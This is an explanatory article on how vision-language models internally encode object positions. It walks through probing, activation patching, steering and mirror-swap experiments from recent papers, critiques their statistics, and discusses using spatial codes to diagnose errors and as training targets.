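# Using the internal spatial codes of vision-language models to diagnose errors and to train

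## How a vision-language model answers a question about position

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text as output. Assistants that describe photographs use VLMs, as do many experimental robots. VLMs have long had trouble with questions about where things are. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested 18 of these models on photographs of household objects, each with four captions that differed only in the preposition. The best model picked the right caption 47.8% of the time, while people picked it every time.

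Newer models do far better on questions about position, but small ones still miss many, and a wrong answer alone gives little hint of its cause. While answering, a VLM computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers have learned to read an object's position from them. Any pattern in those numbers that makes this possible is a *spatial code*. Some researchers use the code to work out why a model answered wrongly, and a few also train the model on it. Both uses are easier to understand after following one question from the picture to the answer.

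### From the picture to the word

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" Suppose the dog is on the left and the model is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with a simple design.

The model first cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. A vision encoder, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, then processes them. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) identifies the encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which means that the image is 336 pixels wide and each patch is 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, of which perhaps forty show some of the dog. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers.

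An encoder of this kind treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies, so the designers have to supply the location separately, as a position encoding. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common designs. InternVL3 adds a learned vector for each cell of the grid, once, before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL rotates certain vectors in every layer by angles proportional to the patch's row and column, so that the influence of one patch on another depends on the offset between them. When Cui and colleagues removed the column part of the encoding from three models, accuracy on left–right questions fell to between 48.0% and 50.1%, about chance, while accuracy on up–down questions changed by at most 5.6 points.

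The encoder's vectors are shorter than the ones the language model works with, so a small network called the projector converts them. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix $W$. It converts the encoder's output $Z_v$ into $H_v = W Z_v$, which has the same width as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers instead. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120. The model places these converted vectors, called visual tokens, before the words of the question, and the language model processes the whole as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls visual tokens placed this way prefix tokens.

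A language model is a stack of layers: 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 64 in the 32-billion version. The vector that a token holds after a given layer is its activation at that layer. At the bottom of the stack the activation of the word "dog" has nothing to do with this particular picture. That changes through attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Kang and colleagues write the update, in simplified form, as

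$$r_{\text{dog}} \leftarrow r_{\text{dog}} + W_{\text{out}} \sum_p \alpha_p\, W_V\, x_p, \qquad \alpha_p \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{dog}}^{\top} k_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{dog}}$ is the activation of the word, $x_p$ is the visual token for patch $p$, and $W_V$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weight $\alpha_p$ is large where a vector computed from the word, $q_{\text{dog}}$, matches one computed from the patch, $k_p$; $d$ is the length of those two vectors. If the weights concentrate on the patches that show the dog, then whatever those patches hold about their location ends up in the activation of the word "dog". The same should happen at "cat". Kang and colleagues argue that it does happen, in the middle layers, and they call the part of the activation that marks the place a spatial ID. (Models often split a long word into pieces.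 LLaVA reads "thermometer" as "therm" and "ometer", and Kang and colleagues then take the last piece as the object-word token.)

After the last layer the model assigns a score, or logit, to every word piece it could produce next. For this question only two of them matter. Writing $\ell$ for a logit, the probability of "left" as against "right" is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{left}} - \ell_{\text{right}})}},$$

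so the model favours "left" whenever $\ell_{\text{left}}$ is the larger. In a multiple-choice test the experimenter compares the logits of the option letters in the same way.

### Tools for reading and changing the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one, a researcher collects the activation of "dog" from many pictures, labels each by the side the dog is on, and looks for a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on new pictures, the dog's side can be read from that layer, though the model may not use this information.

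Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on the photograph and on its mirror image, copies the activation of "dog" from the mirrored run into the original one, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", it depended on something in that activation.

Steering needs no second picture at the moment of the test, only a direction worked out beforehand. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, average the activations of object words for each region of the image and add the difference between two averages:

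$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}).$$

If $C_{\text{source}}$ comes from objects on the left and $C_{\text{target}}$ from objects on the right, this should shift the dog to the right in the representation that the later layers use, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. A large vector in any direction can change the answer, so Wang and Xu subtract the effect of a random vector of the same length.

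The remaining tools change the model permanently. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples, here pictures with questions about left and right, and adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 164,000 numbers, compared with 26 million for full fine-tuning.

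The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on which part of the model is trained. In *EmbSpatial-Bench*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned MiniGPT-v2 on spatial questions. Accuracy rose from 43.85% to 78.10% when they trained the projector together with LoRA matrices in the language model, but stayed at 43.76% when they trained the projector alone.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises one quantity, the error on the answer. An auxiliary loss is a second quantity that training minimises beside it:

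$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{code}}.$$

In the example, $L_{\text{answer}}$ is small when the model gives "left" a high probability, and $L_{\text{code}}$ is small when the activation of "dog" matches the spatial code for the dog's true position. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{code}}$.

### Three places where the answer can go wrong

Suppose the model answers "right". Kang and colleagues divide the possible causes by stage.

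A wrong answer about position may begin in the vision encoder. If it mistakes a brown cushion for the dog, the later stages can work correctly and still give the wrong answer. The encoder may also identify the objects correctly, but the model then attaches the cat's location to the word "dog", or attaches no usable location at all. Wang and Xu study a third case, in which the model's activations hold the correct position for both words but this information doesn't affect the answer. A bias towards one word could produce such errors. Cui and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered "left" on 71.0% of left–right questions in a test where "left" was correct on 47.8%.

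A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, gives every one of these errors the same mark. The same five test sets recur throughout this line of research:

- What'sUp, by Kamath and colleagues, has 820 photographs in which each pair of objects appears in four arrangements, with four captions to choose from.
- COCO-Spatial, from the same authors, has 2,687 everyday photographs with two opposite captions each, such as "left of" and "right of".
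- CV-Bench, which Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, introduced, has 2,638 questions on relative position, counting, depth order and relative distance.
- EmbSpatial-Bench, by Du and colleagues, has 3,640 questions on six relations (above, below, left, right, close, far) in indoor scenes.
- BLINK, by Fu, Hu and colleagues, recasts 14 classic computer-vision tasks, relative depth among them, as 3,807 multiple-choice questions.

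Some of these tests isolate spatial reasoning better than others. Kamath and colleagues built theirs because more than 92% of the validation questions in GQA, an older and popular test, mix spatial reasoning with other skills, such as identifying which person is holding an umbrella. But even a test that isolates spatial reasoning records only the answer. On a two-option test, a model that computes the position properly half the time and guesses otherwise will score about 75%, whether it guesses because it processed the image poorly or because the last step failed.

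Correct answers are ambiguous too. Tong and colleagues disabled the image input and found that models still scored nearly 40 points above chance on GQA, from the wording alone. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. In most photographs the farther of two objects also appears higher in the frame, so a model can answer questions about depth by looking at height. Min and colleagues call a question *consistent* if this rule gives the right answer and *counter* if it gives the wrong one. Of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, 976 are consistent and only 129 are counter (in another 101 the heights are too close to call). When they fine-tuned the small Qwen2.5-VL on two million spatial examples, its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% on the consistent questions but fell from 32.6% to 24.0% on the counter questions. Accuracy on the two groups combined rose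 from about 52% to about 57%. Someone who saw only the combined score would conclude that the model had become better at perceiving depth, when it had if anything come to rely more on height.

### Which models this concerns

Probing, patching and steering require access to a model's activations, and training requires access to its weights. The companies that make the strongest closed models give outsiders neither, so nearly all of this research uses models whose weights anyone can download, mostly fairly small ones. Wang and Xu study ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues stop at 14 billion because they lacked the computing power for larger models, and Cui and colleagues stop at 8 billion. LLaVA-1.5, used in several of the experiments, was three years old by the time they were run.

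Model size makes a large difference on these questions. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports scores on the relative-position part of CV-Bench of 58.3% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 82.2% for the 7-billion version, 92.1% for the 30-billion Qwen3-VL and 94.5% for GPT-5, a closed model that now has successors. A fault found in one of the small models may well be absent from the big ones, and none of the findings come from the strongest closed models of late 2026.

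The scores may also depend on how the answer is read from the model. Cui and colleagues ran the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same 650 questions and got about 74%, about 15 points more than *SpatialThinker* reports. They compared the logits of the option letters instead of generating text, which may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues found a similar effect with MiniGPT-v2 before any fine-tuning. It scored 23.93% when they graded the text it wrote and 43.85% when they took the option to which it gave the highest probability.

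### Evidence about an error, or a target in training

A researcher can read a model's spatial codes, without changing its weights, to help locate the source of an error. Suppose the model wrongly answers that the dog is to the right of the cat. If the codes at the words "dog" and "cat" also put the dog on the right, the last stage probably worked correctly on wrong information, and the researcher would look for the error in earlier stages. If the codes put the dog on the left, the researcher would suspect the layers that come after them.

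The spatial code can also serve as a training target. An auxiliary loss penalises the model when the code at "dog" differs from the code for the dog's true place, and training changes the weights until the two agree. For diagnosis, the code only has to track the information behind the answer, but for training, correcting the code also has to improve the answers. This may not happen, because the weights could change so that the code matches the target while the answer comes to depend on something else. After this training, the code is also weaker evidence about why the model answers as it does.

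## Reading an object's position out of the activations

To compare the spatial code at "dog" with the dog's true position, a researcher must first find the code. The activation of "dog" is a list of several thousand numbers, and most of the information in it concerns the word's meaning, the words before it, and the look of this particular dog rather than its position. Kang and colleagues remove this other information by averaging. They move the same object around the picture while holding the question fixed, and keep only the part of the activation that changes.

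### From activation to spatial ID

Kang and colleagues made synthetic images by pasting renders of 55 objects from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models, in pairs onto random natural backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a 4 by 4 grid. Two objects can be placed in the grid in 16 × 15 = 240 ways, so 90 pairs of objects at four sizes give 86,400 images. All images of the same pair get the same question, "Is the x to the left or right of the y?"

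Write $\phi^{(o)}(i,j)$ for the activation, at one chosen layer, of the word for object $o$ when the object is in column $i$ and row $j$ of an $m \times m$ grid. (The paper swaps the two letters in one sentence, but its formulas treat $i$ as the column.) The first step is to average over all the cells and subtract:

$$\bar\phi^{(o)} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,\,j}\phi^{(o)}(i,j), \qquad \Delta^{(o)}(i,j) = \phi^{(o)}(i,j) - \bar\phi^{(o)}.$$

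The mean $\bar\phi^{(o)}$ holds whatever stays the same wherever the object goes, above all the meaning of its name. The remainder $\Delta^{(o)}(i,j)$ is that object's spatial ID for the cell. It still contains accidents of the object and its backgrounds, so the second step averages over the $N$ objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Delta^{(o_n)}(i,j).$$

Kang and colleagues call the result a universal spatial ID. For a 4 by 4 grid there are 16 of them at each layer. The last step reduces these to a horizontal and a vertical direction. For the horizontal one, take every pair of cells in the same row, subtract the ID on the left from the ID on the right, and average the differences:

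$$h = \frac{1}{m\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{j}\sum_{i_1>i_2}\bigl[\Delta(i_1,j)-\Delta(i_2,j)\bigr].$$

With $m = 4$, this is an average of 24 differences. Averaging the differences between pairs in the same column gives the vertical direction $v$.

This example uses invented numbers to show what each step does. Each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the grid is a single row of four columns.

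| Column | "dog" | "cat" | "dog" minus its mean (8, 2) | "cat" minus its mean (1, 7) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 1) | (−2, 8) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| 1 | (7, 2) | (0, 7) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (9, 2) | (2, 7) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (11, 3) | (4, 6) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |

In the raw activations, the first number grows as the object moves right, but it is 5 for a dog at the far left and only 4 for a cat at the far right. Comparing raw values would therefore always place the dog to the right of the cat. Subtracting each word's own mean puts the two animals on the same scale, and averaging over them cancels the small drift in the second number. The first number differs by 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6 across the six pairs of columns, an average of 3.33, so $h$ is (3.33, 0).

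In a new picture, the activation of "dog" is (10.6, 2.5). Subtracting (8, 2) gives (2.6, 0.5). The part along $h$ is 2.6, which is closest to column 3's value of 3, so the code puts the dog at the far right.

This reading requires the mean for "dog". If a word was not in the extraction set, the researcher has to collect its mean first or do without one. In their diagnostic experiment, Kang and colleagues project the whole activation onto the two directions without subtracting a mean. This is safe only if the meanings of words have little component along those directions, and in the toy example they have a large one.

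Kang and colleagues ran the extraction on 11 models. When they plotted the 16 IDs along $h$ and $v$, the points formed a rough grid in the middle layers. They also plotted the activations of the words "left" and "right" on the same axes, and "left" fell nearer the IDs from the left side of the picture. The averaging does not guarantee this result, so it is some evidence that the axes are related to how the model uses those words.

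### Why such a code might arise

The attention update described earlier adds information from the visual tokens to the activation of "dog". Kang and colleagues build a short derivation on it, which they present as a sketch. Suppose that the token for patch $p$ is a sum of three parts,

$$x_p = s_p + P\,\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p,$$

where $s_p$ is what the patch shows, $\psi(p)$ is its position encoding, $P$ is a matrix that converts the encoding to the width of the model's vectors, and $\varepsilon_p$ is small. Suppose also that the word "dog" attends to a single patch, $p^*$, the one with the dog in it. The update then adds $W_{\text{out}}W_V x_{p^*}$ to the word. Subtracting the mean over positions removes the content, because the dog looks the same in every cell, and leaves

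$$\Delta(p^*) \approx W_{\text{out}}W_V P\,\bigl(\psi(p^*) - \bar\psi\bigr).$$

The three matrices are fixed once training ends and don't depend on whether the object is a dog or a cat, so the same set of spatial IDs can be used for every object. On this account, attention copies the position encoding, and a fixed linear map turns that copy into the spatial ID.

If that is right, a linear map should be able to predict the IDs from the position encodings. Kang and colleagues fitted one with a limited rank, the number of independent components it may use. With three components, the map accounted for 85.4% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 86.9% in LLaMA-3.2-Vision 11B and 90.3% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. With two, it accounted for 45.8%, 61.0% and 60.5%, respectively.

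These numbers are hard to judge. The map is tested on the same IDs used to fit it. If the fit uses one point per grid cell, three random components would explain about 20% of the variance on average (3 out of 15 dimensions), so 85% is well above chance. But any code that varies smoothly across the picture will fit a smooth position encoding fairly well, whether or not attention copied one from the other. It is also odd that a flat grid should need three components. Kang and colleagues suggest that the third represents distance from the centre. But their formula does not centre the encodings before the fit, so one component could instead capture the average encoding, which predicts nothing, and leave two for the grid.

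The sketch fits LLaVA, whose vision encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch. It fits Qwen2.5-VL less well, because that model's rotations encode position without changing the content that attention copies. Earlier layers would first have to write the position into that content. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* that something like this happens. They swapped the position codes of two objects in the key vectors of image patches (the $k_p$ of the attention formula) before the rotation, and the models tended to report the colour of the wrong object.

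The sketch fits video models even less well. Kang and colleagues found similar codes for time in the activations for object words, including in two models that receive frame times as ordinary text. They conclude that such codes can also form without an explicit position encoding.

### Other ways to get at a position

Spatial IDs require pictures in which the researcher can put any object anywhere. With ordinary photographs and known positions, a trained probe is the more practical tool. The usual version for coordinates is ridge regression, which picks weights $w$ to minimise

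$$\sum_n \bigl(y_n - w^{\top}a_n\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $a_n$ is the activation in picture $n$, $y_n$ is the object's position, and $\alpha$ penalises large weights.

A probe and an average can give different directions even when both work. Suppose an object's position changes only the first number of an activation, while background brightness changes the first and second numbers equally. Averaging over backgrounds gives the direction (1, 0), which is how the activation changes as the object moves, so the average is the natural choice for steering. The best probe has weights close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the brightness, and this makes the probe better for reading the position from a single picture.

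The form of the probe matters too. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if two image patches belong to the same object. A linear probe can't do this because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. If a dog patch scores $a$ and a cat patch scores $b$, then a dog–cat pair scores $a+b$, which lies between the two same-object scores, $2a$ and $2b$. A quadratic probe, which multiplies the features of one patch with those of the other, reached 90.2% accuracy on the DINOv2-Large encoder. A linear probe is enough for a relation like "left of", which depends only on the difference between two positions.

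Wang and Gao (2026) use averages in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, but for objects at arbitrary places in 3D scenes. The scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and a moving camera films each scene in 16 frames. Wang and Gao read the spatial code from the visual tokens instead of the words. For each object, they average the activations of the patches it covers, weighting each patch by how much of it the object fills, and then average over the frames.

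Next they average each kind of object, say red cubes, over all the scenes in which it appears. The scenes place objects at random, so position should average out and leave a prototype of "red cube". There are 24 prototypes, one for each combination of shape and colour. A singular value decomposition gives the main directions along which the prototypes lie, and these form the columns of a matrix $W$. Wang and Gao then remove everything along those directions from every activation $a$:

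$$\tilde a = a - WW^{\top}a.$$

Kang and colleagues subtract one word's mean, whereas this formula deletes a whole subspace. The formula works without knowing which object an activation belongs to, but it also removes any spatial information inside the subspace. In the toy example, the means (8, 2) and (1, 7) span the plane, so projecting them out would leave nothing. Real activations have many more dimensions, and Wang and Gao remove only 23 of about 4,000.

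They checked the choice of removing 23 directions on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The correlation between how close objects are in the scene and how similar their activations are rose from 0.31 with 4 directions removed to 0.55 with 11 and 0.61 with 23, then stayed flat. A correlation of the same kind was 0.01 with nothing removed. As the number of directions removed rose from 4 to 23, the accuracy of a classifier predicting colour from the remaining activations fell from 42% to 13%, about chance for eight colours.

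Projecting out the average activation for each object identity can expose a spatial code that identity information obscures. This method depends on identity and position being independent, which is easy to arrange in synthetic scenes but false in most photographs. For example, birds are mostly high in the frame and shoes mostly low, so their averages would contain some position information, which the projection would also remove.

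### Codes for which object is which

A model also has to keep track of which features belong to the same object, a task known as binding. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. Assouel and colleagues study how models tell such combinations apart. They give a model an image of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", and the model has to name the missing object.

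Assouel and colleagues describe three steps, each carried out by different attention heads (units that run in parallel within a layer). In Qwen2-VL, heads in layers 12 to 16 find the location of each object that the caption has already named. Heads in layers 18 and 19 determine the location of the object not yet named, and later heads use that location to retrieve its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the location codes position IDs, and estimate them by averaging a head's output over many images in which the object has the same place in the arrangement. An earlier version of the work, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), used an even simpler method on the key vectors of the patches, subtracting the average key of an object at place A from the average key at place B.

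The position IDs seem to depend more on where an object is relative to the other objects than on where it is in the picture. To test this, Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a 2 by 2 block and placed the block in each corner of a 3 by 3 grid. All four placements cover the centre cell, so an object there keeps the same position in the picture while its position within the block changes. In the Qwen models, the activations at the end of the caption followed the object's position within the block, though the difference was less pronounced in the LLaVA models.

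The grids of averaged IDs from Kang and colleagues can't show whether the model stores where the dog is or only which object is further left. Suppose the activation of "dog" held only −1 when the dog is to the left of the other object, +1 when it is to the right and 0 when they share a column. Averaged over the 15 cells where the other object can be, the values for the dog's four columns would be −0.80, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.80. These are evenly spaced, as they would be if the activation stored the column itself. One could distinguish the two cases by keeping the dog in place and moving the other object. The two lines of work also read activations at different tokens, and a model could well store an absolute position at the object word and a relative one at the end of the prompt.

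An order code is of little use for questions about how far left an object is, but it is the better code to examine when a model mixes up several similar objects. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL named the missing object correctly 91.2% of the time when the objects had distinct colours and shapes, but only 69.0% of the time when they shared them. Replacing the model's codes in the hard images with averaged codes from the easy ones raised accuracy on the hard images to 80.1%, so blurred codes caused at least some of the errors.

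Photographs have no grid to define the order, so Assouel and colleagues had the model list the objects in the image and used the order of its list.

### Token, layer, prompt and number of objects

An object's position can be read from the token for its name, but some position information spreads to neighbouring tokens. Kang and colleagues also extracted IDs from the words "left" and "right" in the question. In a steering test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, IDs from the object words succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 39% for IDs from "left" and "right". The best token can also change with the question. When Kang and colleagues asked about an object's colour, the location information that mattered was in the colour words. Assouel and colleagues read the comma after each object's description, where the model has already processed both words of a description such as "red square".

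The best layer for reading position depends on the token and on the criterion used to choose the layer. In Qwen2-VL, position was clearest at the described objects in layers 14 to 17 and at the final token in layers 18 to 21. By layers 23 to 26, the final token mostly held colour and shape. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and Gao chose layer 17 when they wanted the layer that best preserves which objects are neighbours, and layer 12 when they wanted the layer where a probe predicted coordinates best. A researcher who tries all the layers and reports the best one should choose it on one set of pictures and test it on another.

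The wording of the prompt seems to matter little. Kang and colleagues repeated the extraction with "Is there an x or y in the image?" and the IDs for each cell were close to the original ones. This is weaker evidence for the first object, because when the model processes "dog" in "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", it has not yet reached the words that make the question spatial. The second object is a better test because the two prompts have diverged by then.

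The method also works with fewer than 90 pairs of objects. IDs from 6, 20 and 56 pairs clustered by cell in the middle layers, and $h$ and $v$ together explained about half or more of their variance each time. Changing the size of the objects had a larger effect, lowering the share explained by 10 to 20%, though it stayed at about half or above.

### When not to trust the reading

In some models, the horizontal axis $h$ and the vertical axis $v$ are highly correlated, and Kang and colleagues suggest that those models may confuse the two directions. The correlation also distorts the measured positions. If both axes have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, a dog that moves one unit to the right will also seem to move 0.6 units vertically. Solving for both coordinates at once removes this false movement but amplifies noise. The variance of each coordinate grows by a factor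 of $1/(1-c^2)$, where $c$ is the cosine, or about 5 when $c = 0.9$. Extracting the axes again from a different half of the objects would help show whether the correlation is a stable property of the model.

A small share of variance is harder to interpret, because it depends on what the total includes. Kang and colleagues' two axes explain about half the variance of the spatial IDs, but averaging had already removed the object's identity from those IDs. Wang and Gao use the variance of the whole activation as the total, of which position explains 0.085% and colour 11.86%. The figures of one half and 0.085% for position could both be true of the same model. The 0.085% also depends on directions from a probe that hardly worked, predicting the $x$-coordinate on new scenes slightly worse than a constant guess would ($R^2 = -0.09$). This may be partly because the probe had to predict scene coordinates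 while the camera moved and rolled.

High accuracy can be just as misleading. With 300 photographs and activations of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has more weights than examples and can almost always separate the photographs into any two groups. A perfect score on the training pictures is therefore not evidence that the activations encode position, and the score on new pictures needs a baseline. Li and colleagues report 90.2% for a probe that judges whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The same type of probe scored only 76.3% on MAE, an encoder of similar design with different training, so the probe alone can't account for the 90.2%.

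A control task trains the same probe on labels that have nothing to do with position. The simplest version shuffles "left" and "right" among the pictures. Accuracy on new pictures should then drop to 50%. If it stays high, the test pictures probably overlap with the training pictures, for instance because frames from one scene ended up in both sets. Wang and Gao avoid this by keeping all the frames of a scene in the same set. A harder control randomly assigns a side to each kind of object, so that every dog is labelled "left" and every cat "right" wherever they are. A probe can learn this by recognising the animal. If it scores 90% on this control and 92% on the true positions, the 92% is weak evidence of a spatial code, particularly if dogs happen to be on the left in most of the photographs. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

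For their neighbourhood measure, Wang and Gao shuffle the activations among the objects of a scene 1,000 times and compare the true assignment with the average over the shuffles. Some scenes have only three objects, which allow only six different assignments, so the comparison needs many scenes to be reliable.

A shuffled-label control can't show whether a probe is reading the target or a property correlated with it. Wang and Gao's probe did better on the $z$-coordinate ($R^2 = 0.28$), which they attribute to depth cues in the image. But all their objects rest on the floor, and the scene generator sets $z$ equal to the object's radius, so the probe may have measured object size instead.

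## Testing whether the model uses the code and whether the code comes from the image

A spatial code is a sound basis for diagnosing errors only if the model's answer depends on the code and the code depends on the image. A probe can pass every control and still read information that the model doesn't use to answer, so researchers also change the code and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Even if it does, the code may depend little on the image. For example, a model can guess from a question about a lamp and a rug that the lamp is probably higher, without using the image, and an activation that holds this guess would look much like a spatial code.

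### Mirror swapping

Kang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the code with mirror swapping, their name for activation patching between a photograph and its mirror image. At a chosen layer of the run on a COCO-Spatial photograph, they swap in the activations from the mirrored run for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, or only the object words. They measure the effect as

$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirror}}}.$$

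Each $P$ is the probability of the answer that is right for the original photograph. If $P$ is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.3 after patching, the shift is 0.75, so the patch has three quarters of the effect of mirroring the whole photograph.

Part of the outcome follows from the design. Before the first layer, the text tokens are identical in both runs, so swapping them has no effect, while swapping the visual tokens is equivalent to swapping the picture. After the last layer, the model's answer comes from a text token, so swapping all the text tokens must produce the mirrored answer. The influence therefore had to pass from the visual tokens to the text tokens at some point, and the experiment locates this change in the middle layers. The design did not guarantee that swapping only the object words would change the answer, but it did, though only within a narrow band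 of those layers. Presumably the object words do not yet contain the position before that band, and other tokens already contain it after the band. Swapping an equal number of randomly chosen other words had little effect.

The control is less convincing. Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with recoloured pictures instead of mirrored ones, and the belief shift swung between about −20 and 20, which they describe as noise. The formula probably causes these swings. Recolouring hardly changes the answer to a question about left and right, so the denominator is close to zero. If the probability is 0.90 for the original, 0.89 for the recoloured picture and 0.80 after patching, the shift comes out as 10. The raw changes in probability would have shown more clearly whether the swaps were harmless.

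### Steering and what noise does to the answer

Mirror swapping copies everything that an object word's activation holds. Steering tests the spatial ID alone. For cell $(i,j)$ of the $m \times m$ grid, Kang and colleagues add the ID of that cell to the object word and subtract the ID of the mirrored cell:

$$r \leftarrow r + \Delta(i,j) - \Delta(m-1-i,\,j).$$

The two cells are in the same row, so the subtraction largely cancels the vertical part. On 100 COCO photographs, IDs from the right of the grid made "right" more probable and IDs from the left made "left" more probable, whichever answer was correct. In LLaVA, horizontal steering had no effect on answers about above and below, and vertical steering had no effect on answers about left and right. Moving one object's ID away from the other object made "far" more probable, and moving it between two others made "yes" more probable when the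 question was whether it lay between them. A disturbance without spatial content would not shift the answers in such specific directions.

In a larger test on 11 models, Kang and colleagues chose the ID most likely to reverse the model's preference between the two answers to each COCO-Spatial question. The median share of reversals, the result most often quoted, was 64.4% in their figure caption and 64.6% in the text. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%.

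Adding a noise vector with no spatial meaning still changes nearly three answers in ten, so a reversed answer is weak evidence by itself. Only the excess over noise, about 35 points between the medians, supports the claim that the vector's direction matters. Even this excess may somewhat overstate the effect, because Kang and colleagues picked the three layers where steering worked best and measured the noise at those same layers. A model that lost all its information and guessed would reverse about half its answers, which makes the 64% less impressive, although the noise result suggests that most of the models were not just guessing.

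Noise probably has such a large effect because the vectors are so long. Kang and colleagues scale the IDs to five times the length of the word's own activation, and argue that subtracting the opposing ID limits the total length. But IDs from opposite sides of the picture point in partly opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other gives a longer vector. In the toy example with the dog and the cat, subtracting (−3, 0) from (3, 0) gives (6, 0). After such a vector is added, the word's original activation is only a small part of the total, so the experiment comes closer to replacing the activation than to adjusting it slightly.

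Kang and colleagues also report an average above-chance influence of 43.6%, without defining it further. It may be the mean of the differences between steering and noise in each model. It cannot be the difference between the two medians, which is 34.9 points. Suppose that steering reverses 50%, 64% and 95% of the answers in three models and that noise reverses 30%, 29% and 5%. The medians differ by 35 points, but the mean of the three differences is 48 points.

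The effect also depends on where the vector is added. In a comparison of four models, adding the object-word IDs at the object words of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed 81% of its answers, while adding them at the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the figures were 46% and 26%. The code has its largest effect at the object words in both models, but in LLaVA steering there still left more than half of the answers unchanged.

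A model can respond to an inserted vector that it would never produce itself. Mirror swapping inserts only activations that arise in an ordinary run, so it gives better evidence that the model relies on the code when answering normal questions.

### Where the code is formed

The object words must get their position information from somewhere, and Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, trace most of it to the vision encoder. (Kelly Cui led this work. Enhao Cui led the separate study that removed the column part of the position encoding.)

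Kelly Cui's group changes an object's position code without changing what is in the picture. For example, one picture shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row from left to right, and the prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". A second picture shows the same squares in reverse order. The researchers copy the red square's visual tokens from the right of the second picture into the left of the first, and the blue square's tokens from the left into the right. The colours in the first picture stay where they were, but the red square now carries the code for the right and the blue square the code for the left. If the model relies on these codes, its answer should change from "red" to "blue".

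Copying only the tokens that cover the squares did not reliably change the answer, but copying the whole vertical strip around each square, including the background, did. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this worked at every point from the encoder's output to about layer 24 of 28. The background above and below an object therefore carries part of the code for its position. A linear probe also suggests this. Kelly Cui and colleagues trained it only on tokens from the squares, yet it still marked out bands on the plain background in line with the squares.

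In Qwen2-VL-7B, the picture has 12 by 12 tokens. Each square covers four tokens, so the two squares cover eight. Each strip is four columns wide and runs the full height of the picture, so the two strips cover 96 of the 144 tokens. The object's position can be read from its own patches with almost perfect accuracy, but changing the code there is not enough to change the answer, because most of what makes the code effective lies outside those patches.

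To see what the language model adds, the group removed the encoder's code. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 100% to 60% on coloured squares and from 100% to 43% on pictures of real objects, where chance is 33%. With the encoder's code removed, swapping only the squares' tokens did reverse answers, in layers 11 to 20. Kelly Cui and colleagues conclude that the language model can build its own code, which supports the encoder's and partly replaces it when it is missing.

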